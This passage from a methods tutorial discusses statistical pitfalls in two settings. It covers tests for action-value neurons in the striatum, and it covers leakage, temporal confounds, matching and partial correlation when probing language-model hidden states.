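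They then reanalysed recordings from 214 rat neurons that another group had published in 2009. Some neurons were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, and others were in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from it. At a stricter 1% significance level, they classified 32% of the recordings as action-value neurons with the standard analysis and 3.6% with session permutation, where about 2% should have passed by chance. The remaining excess is hard to interpret because each neuron contributed three recordings, from different phases of the task, and neurons from the same session shared one history of action values.

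The drop shows that the 32% is not evidence of value neurons. It is much weaker evidence that there were none, because the test misses most of them. In the simulations, session permutation identified only 29% of the true value neurons, even at the more lenient 5% level. With the same power on the real recordings, the expected result would be 3.6% if about 6% of the neurons tracked an action value. With a power of only 10%, it would be 3.6% if about 20% did. The stricter level used on the real recordings lowers the power and their longer sessions raise it, so neither 6% nor 20% can be ruled out.

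Reviewers of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's paper raised this concern about missed neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein replied that the standard analysis also missed about 60% of the simulated value neurons, and that a neuron involved in the task must match its own session better than other sessions. That requirement is reasonable, but a neuron can meet it and still fail a significance test. They acknowledge in the paper that action-value neurons may exist in the striatum, but say that the claim needs better evidence.

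The reviewers also objected to the choice of recordings, since the group that made them had already described action-value signals in these areas as weak. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not test the upper striatum, where other groups had reported more value neurons, because the raw data were not public.

### Value or policy

The second objection in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein would apply even if neurons had no drift. An animal can learn to prefer the better action without estimating the value of either, for example by storing a single tendency to choose action 1 and adjusting it after each reward. The resulting probability of choosing each action is called the *policy*. Neurons that represent action values would support the theory that the brain computes these values and then compares them, but neurons that represent only the policy would not.

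In the usual model, the policy depends on the difference $Q_1 - Q_2$, so a policy neuron's regression coefficients for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that had a policy but no action values, with neurons that followed the policy. They then fitted action values to its choices and ran the standard analysis. Only 14% of the policy neurons had two significant coefficients with opposite signs, while 38% had exactly one significant coefficient and were therefore misclassified as action-value neurons.

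The error is to treat a nonsignificant coefficient as if it were zero. Suppose that a policy neuron's coefficients for the two action values are each expected to be 1.5 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions, and that the significance threshold is 2. Each coefficient then has about a 31% chance of being significant. If the errors are independent, both are significant about 10% of the time and exactly one is about 43% of the time. When only one is significant, the neuron seems to represent the value of a single action, but which action it seems to represent is due to noise. Similarly, a researcher might regress the activation of a language model's unit on the user's frustration and the assistant's, find that only the first coefficient is significant, and wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't track the assistant's frustration.

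Adding the animal's actual choice as a predictor hardly helped, since 36% of policy neurons still passed. The choice on a single trial is a noisy measure of the underlying choice probability, so the action values can still explain much of the policy.

### Randomising the trials

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a different experiment to deal with both objections. A colour on each trial indicates which of four contexts the animal is in, and the contexts come in random order. The reward probabilities for the two actions are fixed within each context, at (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.1). After the animal has had time to learn all four contexts, the researcher regresses spike counts on these probabilities.

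The probabilities have no autocorrelation because the order is random, so a drifting neuron causes no extra false positives. This holds only if the regression does not use action values estimated from behaviour, because each context's estimated value still changes slowly as the animal learns, even when the contexts are mixed.

To separate value from policy, the regression uses the sum and the difference of the two actions' reward probabilities as predictors. In contexts (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), the difference is the same but the sum rises from 0.6 to 1.4. A neuron that follows only the difference should be equally active in both contexts. A neuron that follows the value of one action should depend on both the sum and the difference. The researcher therefore labels a neuron as action-value only if both coefficients are significant. The sum and difference have to be uncorrelated, which requires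 the two probabilities to have equal variance.

The table gives the share of each kind of simulated neuron that passed as an action-value neuron at the 5% level.

| Analysis | True value neurons | Random-walk neurons | Policy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 42% | 42% | 38% |
| Session permutation | 29% | about 10% | not reported |
| Randomised trials, separate probabilities | 59% | 8.5% | not reported |
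| Randomised trials, sum and difference | 32% | 0.2% | 5% |

In the last of these analyses, a policy neuron passes when its coefficient for the sum is significant by chance, so the result supports action values only if more than 5% of the recorded neurons pass.

A neuron that weights the two values unequally, say $Q_1 - 0.5\,Q_2$, would also pass, and whether it counts as an action-value neuron depends on the definition. A reviewer of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's paper pointed out that some learning models store a separate strength for each action without estimating its reward, and that neurons representing these strengths might be indistinguishable from value neurons.

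The design also prevents researchers from studying how values change during learning, which is what many of them want to study. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend session permutation for that purpose, but they found no way to combine it with the test for policy. Researchers can choose reward probabilities with equal variance, but they cannot control the variance of values estimated from behaviour.

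### The reply from Shin and colleagues

Shin and colleagues reanalysed their earlier recordings from 27 rats that chose the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze for water. The main analysis covered 2,613 neurons in three parts of the striatum, four areas of the frontal cortex and the hippocampus. It used spikes from the two seconds before the rat could start its run to either side. They labelled a neuron as an action-value neuron if the value of either arm was significant at the 2.5% level, so about 5% of neurons should have passed by chance.

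In their first submission, Shin and colleagues used within-block permutation, added past spike counts as predictors, and simulated neurons to estimate how many false positives to expect. In the second, they used a regression model with autocorrelated errors and compared the number of significant neurons before and after circular shifts. The reviewers accepted that such comparisons might address the earlier criticism for a whole population, but they wanted a reliable p-value for each neuron. The editor called the second version a narrow rebuttal.

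The published version uses four tests, all of which had the correct false positive rate in the simulations described earlier. Two replace the behaviour, either with action values from 382 other sessions (session permutation) or with synthetic sessions generated by a learning model fitted to the same rat. The other two replace the neural activity with phase-randomised or amplitude-adjusted surrogates.

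Shin and colleagues found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum when they used synthetic sessions and both kinds of neural surrogate. Session permutation generally gave lower shares, but they were still significant in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. For *chosen value*, the value of the action the rat had just taken, all four tests gave significant results in all eight areas. Chosen value is easier to detect because it can change abruptly whenever the rat switches sides.

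These results are good evidence that some value-related signals survive a proper correction for slow change, but the strength of that evidence is harder to judge. Shin and colleagues used a binomial test to test whether more than 5% of an area's neurons had passed. This assumes that neurons are independent, which those from the same session are not, so a share slightly above 5% is weaker evidence than the binomial p-value indicates.

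### Whether session permutation was too strict

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation understates the number of value neurons in their experiment. Each session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better arm always switched sides between blocks. The left arm's value therefore rose and fell at nearly the same times in any two sessions that began with the better arm on the same side. If the sessions began with the better arm on opposite sides, the value rose in one when it fell in the other. A neuron that tracked the left arm's value would correlate strongly, positively or negatively, with the values from most other sessions, so its correlation with the values from its own session would hardly stand out. Synthetic sessions have a similar problem because they copy the original block structure.

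This argument about power is sound, but it doesn't support Shin and colleagues' conclusion that the tests based on neural surrogates were more accurate. Those tests may have labelled more neurons because they missed fewer true action-value neurons, or because they produced more false positives, as phase randomisation did in Harris's simulations. Which is more likely depends on how slowly the real neurons drifted. Reviewers had asked for simulated neurons that matched the real autocorrelation beyond one trial, and Shin and colleagues replied that extensive attempts had failed, apparently because the real activity changed on many timescales. Session permutation doesn't depend on a model of the neurons' drift, so its lower figures are safer, though it probably misses many neurons.

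To address the question of policy, Shin and colleagues counted the neurons that followed the sum of the two action values and those that followed the difference. Depending on the brain area, 26–63% of the action-value neurons also followed the sum and 13–43% also followed the difference. They conclude that most areas carry a mixture of these signals. They found a similar mixture in monkeys that chose between rewards whose values varied randomly from trial to trial.

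The reviewers of Shin and colleagues' paper doubted that such counts could show which quantities the brain computes. Any weighted sum of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ is also a weighted sum of their total and their difference, so a regression fits equally well with either pair.

Shin and colleagues also report that neurons in every rat brain area represented the sum of the two action values more strongly than the difference. The reward schedule may explain part of this. One arm was good when the other was poor, so the two action values tended to move in opposite directions. When two predictors are negatively correlated, the errors in their coefficients are positively correlated, so neurons with no link to the task will seem to represent the sum more strongly. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had simulated the same schedule and found that the two coefficients' test statistics were correlated even for neurons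 from unrelated experiments.

### Later recordings

Both groups agree that ordinary regression finds too many action-value neurons in block experiments, and some later studies have changed their methods. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* predicts trial-to-trial changes in value from changes in neural activity. This removes most of the slow drift, but also much of the slow signal.

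The strongest newer evidence for action-value neurons comes from *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025). They recorded 5,109 striatal neurons in eight mice that turned a wheel left or right to earn stimulation of their dopamine neurons. One direction produced stimulation on 70% of trials and the other on 10%, and these probabilities switched without warning. The study found that 20.2% of the neurons encoded action value when tested against null distributions that preserved the slow changes in the data. The share was 27.3% in the middle section of the upper striatum and 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens.

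This makes slow drift unlikely to explain all of the reported value signals. It also suggests that the recordings available to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein came from a poor place to look for such signals. But the location cannot explain why the standard analysis labelled 32% of those recordings as action-value neurons.

It remains unclear whether the neurons track action values or policy. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted the mice's choices with models that estimate action values and with models that adjust the policy directly. The models fitted about equally well and made similar trial-by-trial predictions, so the researchers used the value model that fitted best by a small margin. In their task, as in the rats' maze, one action was good when the other was poor, which makes the value of a single action hard to separate from the difference between the two values.

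Some papers still treat the original finding as established. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, a study of monkeys, cites action-value neurons in the upper striatum as a known result. Its claims about its own recordings are more cautious, because the task could not show whether the neurons followed action value, chosen value or another kind of value.

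## Splitting training and test data when samples are close in time

Researchers usually test a probe on data it was not trained on. In *cross-validation*, they divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has served as test data. This protects against overfitting. But neighbouring turns of a conversation are not independent of each other, and cross-validation protects against chance alignments only if the test data are independent of the training data.

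### Interpolating between neighbours

A random split leaks information between training and test data in the same way as the earlier split into odd and even turns. Suppose the researcher trains a new frustration probe on 160 random turns of the 200-turn conversation and tests it on the other 40. About 96% of the test turns have a training turn directly before or after them. If the ratings are first-order autoregressive with an autocorrelation of 0.95, interpolating between the nearest training turns on either side explains about 94% of the variance in the test ratings. This interpolation requires only a way to tell which training turns are close in time to each test turn, not any information about frustration.

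Slowly changing hidden states provide exactly that. Suppose the researcher fits the probe by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For a new hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_i \sum_j (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i)\,\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{ij}\,y_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $y_i$ are the hidden states and ratings of the training turns, with their averages subtracted, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The new hidden state enters only through its dot products with the training hidden states. If those dot products depend mainly on distance in time, the probe interpolates between the ratings of nearby turns. It doesn't matter whether the hidden states drift because the user is losing patience or because the topic has changed.

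### Cross-validation on unrelated series

Harris applied ten-fold cross-validation to the simulated neurons and behaviour described earlier, and counted how often the neurons predicted unrelated behaviour better than a baseline, the average of the training trials. If trials were independent, ten unrelated neurons would beat this baseline in only a few percent of sessions, because the noise in their fitted weights worsens their predictions.

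| How the trials were split | Block variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Contiguous blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Forecasting (training only on earlier trials) | 1% | 61% |

Contiguous blocks fail because a chance match between two slow series usually lasts longer than one fold. Each fold had 20 trials and the behavioural blocks lasted 50 to 70, so most test folds fell within a single behavioural block, next to training trials from that block. In the frustration example, suppose the test fold is turns 81 to 100. If frustration is 4 at turn 80 and 5 at turn 101, it is probably between 4 and 5 for most of the fold, and a slow unit will also stay close to its values at those two turns. Any weights that fit the turns on both sides of the fold will therefore also fit the turns inside it.

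Forecasting removes the training data that come after the test fold. This worked for the block variable, probably because that variable kept switching back and forth. A neuron that happened to step up near the first switch would have to step down near the second to remain a good predictor. The continuous variable often stayed at its new level after a step, and so did the neurons, so a chance match between a step in the variable and a step in a neuron could last until the end of the session. The baseline was also weak for the continuous variable, because the average of all earlier trials is out of date once the variable has moved. Predicting the last known value would have been a stronger baseline.

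The ten folds still come from one session, so they are not ten repeats of the experiment. Cross-validated error can be the test statistic in a session permutation or shift test, but it cannot replace the null distribution.

### Language models as predictors of brain activity

The problems with random splits are clearest in studies that use a language model's hidden states to predict brain activity in people reading or hearing the same text. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, did best, and models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. The researchers concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

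In the main dataset examined in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner recorded one brain image per sentence. The data had been split randomly, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the training and the test data. To exploit this, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that ignores the words. It gives each sentence its own coordinate and then blurs the coordinates within each passage, so sentences from the same passage get similar vectors and sentences from different passages get orthogonal ones.

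Under random splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. Some of that overlap is genuine, since sentences in a passage share a subject as well as being close in time. But a random split also raises a model's score for predicting activity unrelated to the text, such as drowsiness that lasts for a whole passage.

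When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages instead of splitting the data at random, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers reversed. The middle layers predicted best, whereas the early and late layers had predicted best under random splits. Across layers, scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A researcher who used random splits to choose a layer for further study would have chosen one of the worst layers as measured on held-out passages.

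Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis to more models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* and found that layer rankings reversed in two of the three datasets. The third dataset came from electrodes on the brain's surface, whose recordings are probably less autocorrelated than brain scans. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL still predicted brain activity better than the blurred-coordinate model, which cannot score above zero on new passages. But among models that take context into account, the link between predicting brain activity and predicting the next word was no longer significant.

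Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with the criticism of random splits but warned against extending it to the whole field. The three datasets are small and unusual, and studies with more data have found the link with next-word prediction using contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues largely agree. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had split its data at random. They also identified eight studies with random splits, only one of which clearly reported this.

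### Trimmed folds and matched controls

Samples at the edges of a contiguous test fold are still close in time to training samples, so *trimming* discards the samples near each boundary. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared random, contiguous and trimmed folds on brain scans of people listening to long stories. Random folds gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones, and trimming lowered the scores further.

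The gap has to be as long as the autocorrelation to be fully effective. For the frustration ratings, that means a gap of about 60 turns on each side of a 20-turn test fold, which would leave only 60 of the 200 turns for training.

Binhuraib and colleagues also provide a baseline for measuring how much a split leaks. It assigns each moment a set of artificial features whose similarity depends only on distance in time:

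$$A_{ij} = e^{-|i-j|/\ell}.$$

An $\ell$ of about 20 turns would match an autocorrelation of 0.95. If a probe trained on these features predicts the test ratings well, the split lets the probe interpolate in time.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) combined contiguous splits with a range of such controls. The study used eight language models to predict brain activity in three datasets. It compared each result with the strongest available control, such as random features with matching autocorrelation or circularly shifted features. Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity, 67 passed. But averaged over participants, the language models did worse than the strongest control in all three datasets.

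This comparison is strict, because the best of several noisy controls will often beat a model that is as good as any one of them. But the raw scores were also weak. Only 49% of the correlations between predicted and recorded activity were above zero, about what chance would give, although Jia describes positive predictions as widespread. The average correlation was below 0.01 in every dataset. The 67 passes are therefore better treated as candidates for replication than as findings.

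### Holding out whole conversations

The rule for probes is to keep all turns of a conversation in the same fold. With 40 conversations, the researcher can train on 32, test on the other eight, and rotate until each conversation has been in the test set once.

This also prevents a leak that gaps cannot. A language model's hidden state at turn 170 depends on the text of all earlier turns, including any that the probe trained on. Nastase lists resetting the context at fold boundaries among the stricter tests, along with using entirely new texts and words absent from the training data. Nastase also points out that rescaling the whole dataset before splitting it passes information from the test data to the training data. Choosing a layer by its test score also leaks information from the test data.

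*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from random processes with hidden states, then trained probes to recover the *belief state*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median variance explained was 98.6% with random splits, 97.0% with contiguous splits and 97.6% on new sequences, so the probes were clearly recovering real information about the belief state. For one slowly changing process, though, the same three figures were 88%, 64% and 74% in the model Qwen3.5-9B. The contiguous split may have scored lowest because one stretch of a slow process visits only some of its states, which leaves the probe to extrapolate. Splitting a single sequence can therefore either overstate or understate a probe's accuracy on new sequences.

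Conversations that share a prompt, question or template also belong in the same fold. Otherwise, a probe can identify the question and reproduce its label. He et al. found a similar problem in probes for categories of words. In their original split, 37% of the positive test examples had another form of the same word in the training data. When they kept all forms of a word together, median accuracy for the fully trained model fell by 0.06, and accuracy for one category fell to chance.

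Leakage can even push accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired, nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. A random split often puts one prompt of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe then gives the test prompt its partner's label, which is wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24% with the random split and 56% when both prompts in each pair stayed on the same side of the split.

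Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into language models' written reasoning and let the models continue. They trained probes to predict whether Gemma 2 9B would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Each question had up to 15 continuations, so a random split would often have put the same question in both the training and test data. Keeping all continuations of a question together changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, so recognising individual questions contributed little to the probes' accuracy.

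The labels affected probe accuracy far more than the split did. Jia and Mu first assigned labels with a keyword rule, and the probes reached 99.9% accuracy. When a language model judged the ambiguous cases instead, accuracy on the same hidden states fell to 75.0%. The keyword labels had depended partly on the type of error inserted, which the probes could detect.

A stricter test holds out a whole category of examples. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) first kept all variants of each problem in one fold, then trained its error-detecting probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever type was held out, which is good evidence that the probes did not depend on the surface signs of particular errors.

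### Cues that recur in every conversation

Holding out whole conversations tests whether a relation carries over to new ones, but a relation produced by a shared driver can carry over too. In the earlier example, the ratings rose by 0.02 per turn in every conversation, with independent noise around the trend. A probe that read only the turn number would explain about 84% of the variance within a new 200-turn conversation. Splitting by conversation can't prevent this, because turn number predicts the ratings in the test conversations just as it does in the training ones.

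The brain studies still had this problem after the researchers corrected the splits. Hadidi and colleagues built a simple model from word rate and position in the passage, sentence or story. With contiguous splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL in two of the three datasets. It also accounted for more than 98% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT2-XL.

Other cues can recur in the same way. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma ignored 94.5% of the errors inserted into school arithmetic but only 37.4% of those in harder reasoning tasks. A probe could therefore do well on new questions just by recognising the kind of task. They tested one probe against human labels on each kind of task separately. Compared with always guessing that the model had ignored the error, the probe was 21 points more accurate on general-knowledge questions, no better on arithmetic, and 6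 points worse on the harder reasoning tasks. They attribute the last result to too much arithmetic in the training sample.

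## Controlling for position, elapsed time and correlated variables

A researcher can run a valid test of independence and still be wrong about what a probe tracks. In the earlier examples, a probe that responded only to error messages passed the session permutation test, and one that tracked only the turn number predicted ratings in held-out conversations.

To rule out such explanations, the researcher has to identify the other variable, measure it, and test how much of the match remains after controlling for it.

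### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a similar doubt about probes for grammar. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might succeed because the hidden states encode grammar, or because it has memorised a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe on these labels. This probe could succeed at its *control task* only by memorising the labels. They defined *selectivity* as the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy.

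*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes a probing experiment that controls for position. The researchers took the hidden state at each token of a model's written reasoning and copied it into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state *recovering* if the model answered correctly and *failed* if it did not. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a separate linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state. Early states led to correct answers more often than late ones, so a probe could beat chance by inferring position.

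The *origin control* gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only from position. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there.

A small example shows how the two controls differ. Four conversations, A to D, have four turns each, and each turn is labeled calm (0) or frustrated (1).

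| Labels for A, B, C, D | Turn 50 | Turn 100 | Turn 150 | Turn 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Within-position control | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| Origin control | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

Suppose a probe's score is the turn number, and the real labels mark 8 frustrated and 8 calm moments, which form 64 pairs. The frustrated moment is later in 42 pairs and at the same turn in 12, which count half, so the AUROC is $(42+6)/64 = 0.75$. Shuffling labels within positions leaves the number of frustrated labels at each turn unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.75 and the selectivity is zero, as it should be for a probe that tracks only position.

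With the origin labels, the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, so its selectivity is 0.25 even though it depends only on the turn number. The origin control tests whether a probe can pick out arbitrary positions, and it can fail to detect a probe that relies on a simple trend. The within-position control is more relevant to a shared driver. However, even a perfect frustration probe would have a selectivity of only 0.25 under this control, because turn number already predicts the labels well.

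The next table gives AUROCs for some of the real probes.

| Probe | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of 25 tasks | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, object counting | 0.877 | 0.642 | 0.531 | 0.235 | 0.346 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multistep arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.132 | 0.180 |
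| Qwen 2.5 7B, causal judgement | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 | −0.021 | 0.042 |

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 25 tasks in both models and averaged 0.263 for Qwen, so position does not explain the overall result. Position still matters much more for some tasks than for others. The probes for object counting and multistep arithmetic scored almost the same, but a control using only the success rate at each position reached an AUROC of 0.53 on object counting and 0.70 on multistep arithmetic.

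The within-position shuffle also mixes labels from different questions. States from easy questions might recover the answer more often, so a probe could beat this control by recognising easy questions, without distinguishing between states within the same question. The shuffle also breaks up any runs of similar labels along a chain of reasoning, so it provides a baseline score but not a trustworthy null distribution. Swapping whole label sequences between questions of similar length would preserve both the success rate and the runs within each sequence.

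### Baselines that use only time

A researcher can also predict the target from elapsed time alone and compare the result with the probe's. How well time predicts the target may depend on where the negative examples come from. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes on models that answer questions about videos, to tell whether the model had already received the evidence it needed. Elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950 when all the "not ready" examples came from before the evidence appeared, but 0.527 when they came from both before and after. Under the strictest sampling, where elapsed time was close to chance, the probes still scored between 0.733 and 0.905 in seven models.

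Sampling cannot always stop elapsed time from predicting readiness. If the model sees everything from the start of the video up to the current moment, evidence remains available once it appears, so later moments are more likely to be ready. On three such datasets, elapsed time alone scored 0.63, 0.63 and 0.72, and the probe scored about 0.1 higher on each. The relevant result is the probe's margin over elapsed time, rather than its margin over 0.5.

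Ben-Ami and colleagues also built a comparison in which elapsed time cannot help. Each set combines two questions about the same video with two windows of footage, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. Every window is therefore ready for one question and not the other. A readout that depends only on the window, such as elapsed time or brightness, gives the same value for both questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A readout that depends only on the question also has an AUROC of 0.5. Across 1,208 sets, the probe scored 0.727, which must come from the combination of question and footage.

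In written reasoning, the length of the text can serve as the clock. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the step at which a wrong mathematical solution became unrecoverable, meaning that new attempts from that point on almost never reached the right answer. Such steps tend to come late. In solutions by a model with 4 billion parameters, the median was 70% of the way through. The researchers therefore tried a rule that uses no hidden states. For a solution of $L$ steps, it predicts

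$$t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

with a single fraction $f$ fitted on other problems.

The rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of 2,289 held-out solutions. Probes trained to predict that place averaged 46.3%, and none of the ten training runs beat the rule. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may add a little information. The researchers would probably have judged the probes a success if they had compared them only with random guesses.

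### When the text states the time

The input text sometimes states the date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect when a model's knowledge of a fact, such as who coaches a football team, was out of date. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026. The model's knowledge could be out of date only if the fact had changed after its training data ended, so the outdated cases clustered in questions about later years, and a probe could do well just by using the year.

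To control for this, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probes again using only questions about years after each model's training cutoff.

| Model | AUROC before control | AUROC after control | Best layer before | Best layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 30 | 24 |
| Mistral | 0.973 | 0.929 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 8 | 10 |
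| Gemma 9B | 0.961 | 0.825 | 10 | 33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.942 | 0.844 | 10 | 13 |

The average drop was only 0.07, but the best layer changed in five of the six models. In Gemma 9B it moved by 23 layers, so anyone who used the first analysis to choose which layer to study would have chosen the wrong one.

Elbadry and colleagues seem to go too far in treating the 0.07 as an upper limit on how much the year contributed. The restricted questions still cover more than one year for most models, so if outdated facts are more common in the later years, a probe can still score higher by using the year. Comparing only questions about the same year would remove this advantage.

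They also asked pairs of models with different training cutoffs the same questions. For facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, the probe on the older model almost always gave the higher score. This is good evidence that the scores depend on more than the question, but weaker evidence against the year as an explanation, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. Two probes that respond only to the year could produce the same pattern if they had learned different threshold years.

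### Matching and stratification

*Matching* compares only moments at similar positions. One of Subhnil and colleagues' probes estimated, at each step of a solution, the chance that the final answer would be correct. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimate was 0.035 lower at the step where a solution became unrecoverable than at the solution's other steps. The difference shrank to 0.005 when they compared that step only with others whose relative position, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.15 of its own. Most of the original difference, which could look like a reaction to the mistake, therefore came from where these steps tend to occur. In a smaller model, matching reduced the difference from 0.021 to 0.002, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

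*Stratification* divides the data into groups that are similar on the other variables and compares cases within each group. The same probe wrongly predicted success for 81% of the larger model's unrecoverable solutions, but for only 47% of its *near misses*, which ended in a wrong answer although new attempts could still have succeeded. The two kinds of solution also differed in length and in how often new attempts from earlier points succeeded, so Subhnil and colleagues grouped the solutions by length and by the highest success rate at any point. The probe made more errors on the unrecoverable solutions in seven of eight groups for the larger model and in all five for the smaller one.

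Both methods are easy to check because they don't assume any particular relation between position and score, but they quickly run out of data. Three control variables with five levels each give 125 groups, and many will be empty. Wider groups contain more data, but position still varies inside them.

Matching also does nothing about chance alignment, so the matched difference still needs a null distribution, for example from session permutation.

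### Regressing out position

Regression uses all the data at once. The researcher fits the scores and the ratings as functions of turn number, subtracts the fitted values, and correlates the residuals. This *residualising* gives the *partial correlation*. If the fitted functions are straight lines, it equals

$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}},$$

where $r_{xt}$ and $r_{yt}$ are the correlations of the scores and the ratings with turn number. The frustration scores and ratings correlate at 0.8. If each also correlates with turn number at 0.85, the partial correlation is $0.0775/0.2775$, or 0.28. If each correlates with turn number at 0.9, it is −0.05.

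Controlling for turn number can reverse a conclusion. Martorell and Bianchi regressed models' ratings of their own states on the probe score and the logarithm of the turn number, which fitted better than the turn number itself. Without the turn term, the association between rating and probe score was significantly positive in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and emotional state, and significantly negative in 11. With the turn term, it was significantly positive in 13 and significantly negative in 2. For wellbeing, the association changed from significantly negative to significantly positive in two models.

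The same method works for other variables. Subhnil and colleagues' probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.814 in the smaller model and 0.809 in the larger one. When they regressed five variables out of its scores (solution length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length, and whether the answer was a number), the AUROCs fell to 0.729 and 0.722.

These adjusted figures could be too high, because a linear regression does not remove curved relations between the scores and the five variables. They could also be too low. A model may write more when a task is hard for it, which would make length partly a result of the difficulty that the probe detects. Removing length would then remove some of the real signal.

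A classifier that used eleven features of the text and no hidden states scored 0.778 and 0.773. The probe beat it by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance. But adding the probe's score to the classifier improved it by about 0.04, so the hidden states carried some information that those features lacked.

### When the real signal grows with time

Like detrending, residualising can remove real tracking. Suppose 99% of the variance in users' frustration comes from a steady climb that is the same in every conversation. One probe measures frustration plus noise, and the noise has a fifth of the variance of frustration. Another probe measures only turn number, with the same amount of noise. Both correlate with frustration at 0.91. Regressing out turn number reduces the first probe's correlation to 0.22 and the second's to zero. The frustration probe is better, but its advantage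 is small and would be hard to detect in one conversation.

Turn number can be a cause of the target as well as a rival explanation. Users may become frustrated because the conversation is long, and the probe may respond to that frustration. In this case the climb in the score is real tracking, and subtracting it is a mistake. But if turn number raises the score and the frustration separately, subtracting the climb is right. When the climb is the same in every conversation, the data look the same in both cases, so no regression can distinguish them. A low partial correlation then means that the data contain little evidence about frustration apart from turn number, and the probe may still respond to frustration.

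Flexible curves make this problem worse within a single conversation. A curve that bends every 20 turns will absorb most of a gradual loss of patience along with any effect of position. Subtracting each turn's average across many conversations avoids this.

### Partial correlation with repeated sequences

Residuals usually change slowly too, so a partial correlation needs a null distribution that allows for autocorrelation. Harris proposed a test for this situation that requires several independent sequences but does not assume the series are stationary. For conversation $i$, let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the scores, $\mathbf{y}_i$ the ratings and $\mathbf{z}_i$ the control variable, such as the share of the installation that is complete. The test checks whether the ratings match the scores from the same conversation better than those from another conversation $j$, after accounting for the control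 variable in both.

With linear regression, the comparison for one pair of conversations works as follows:

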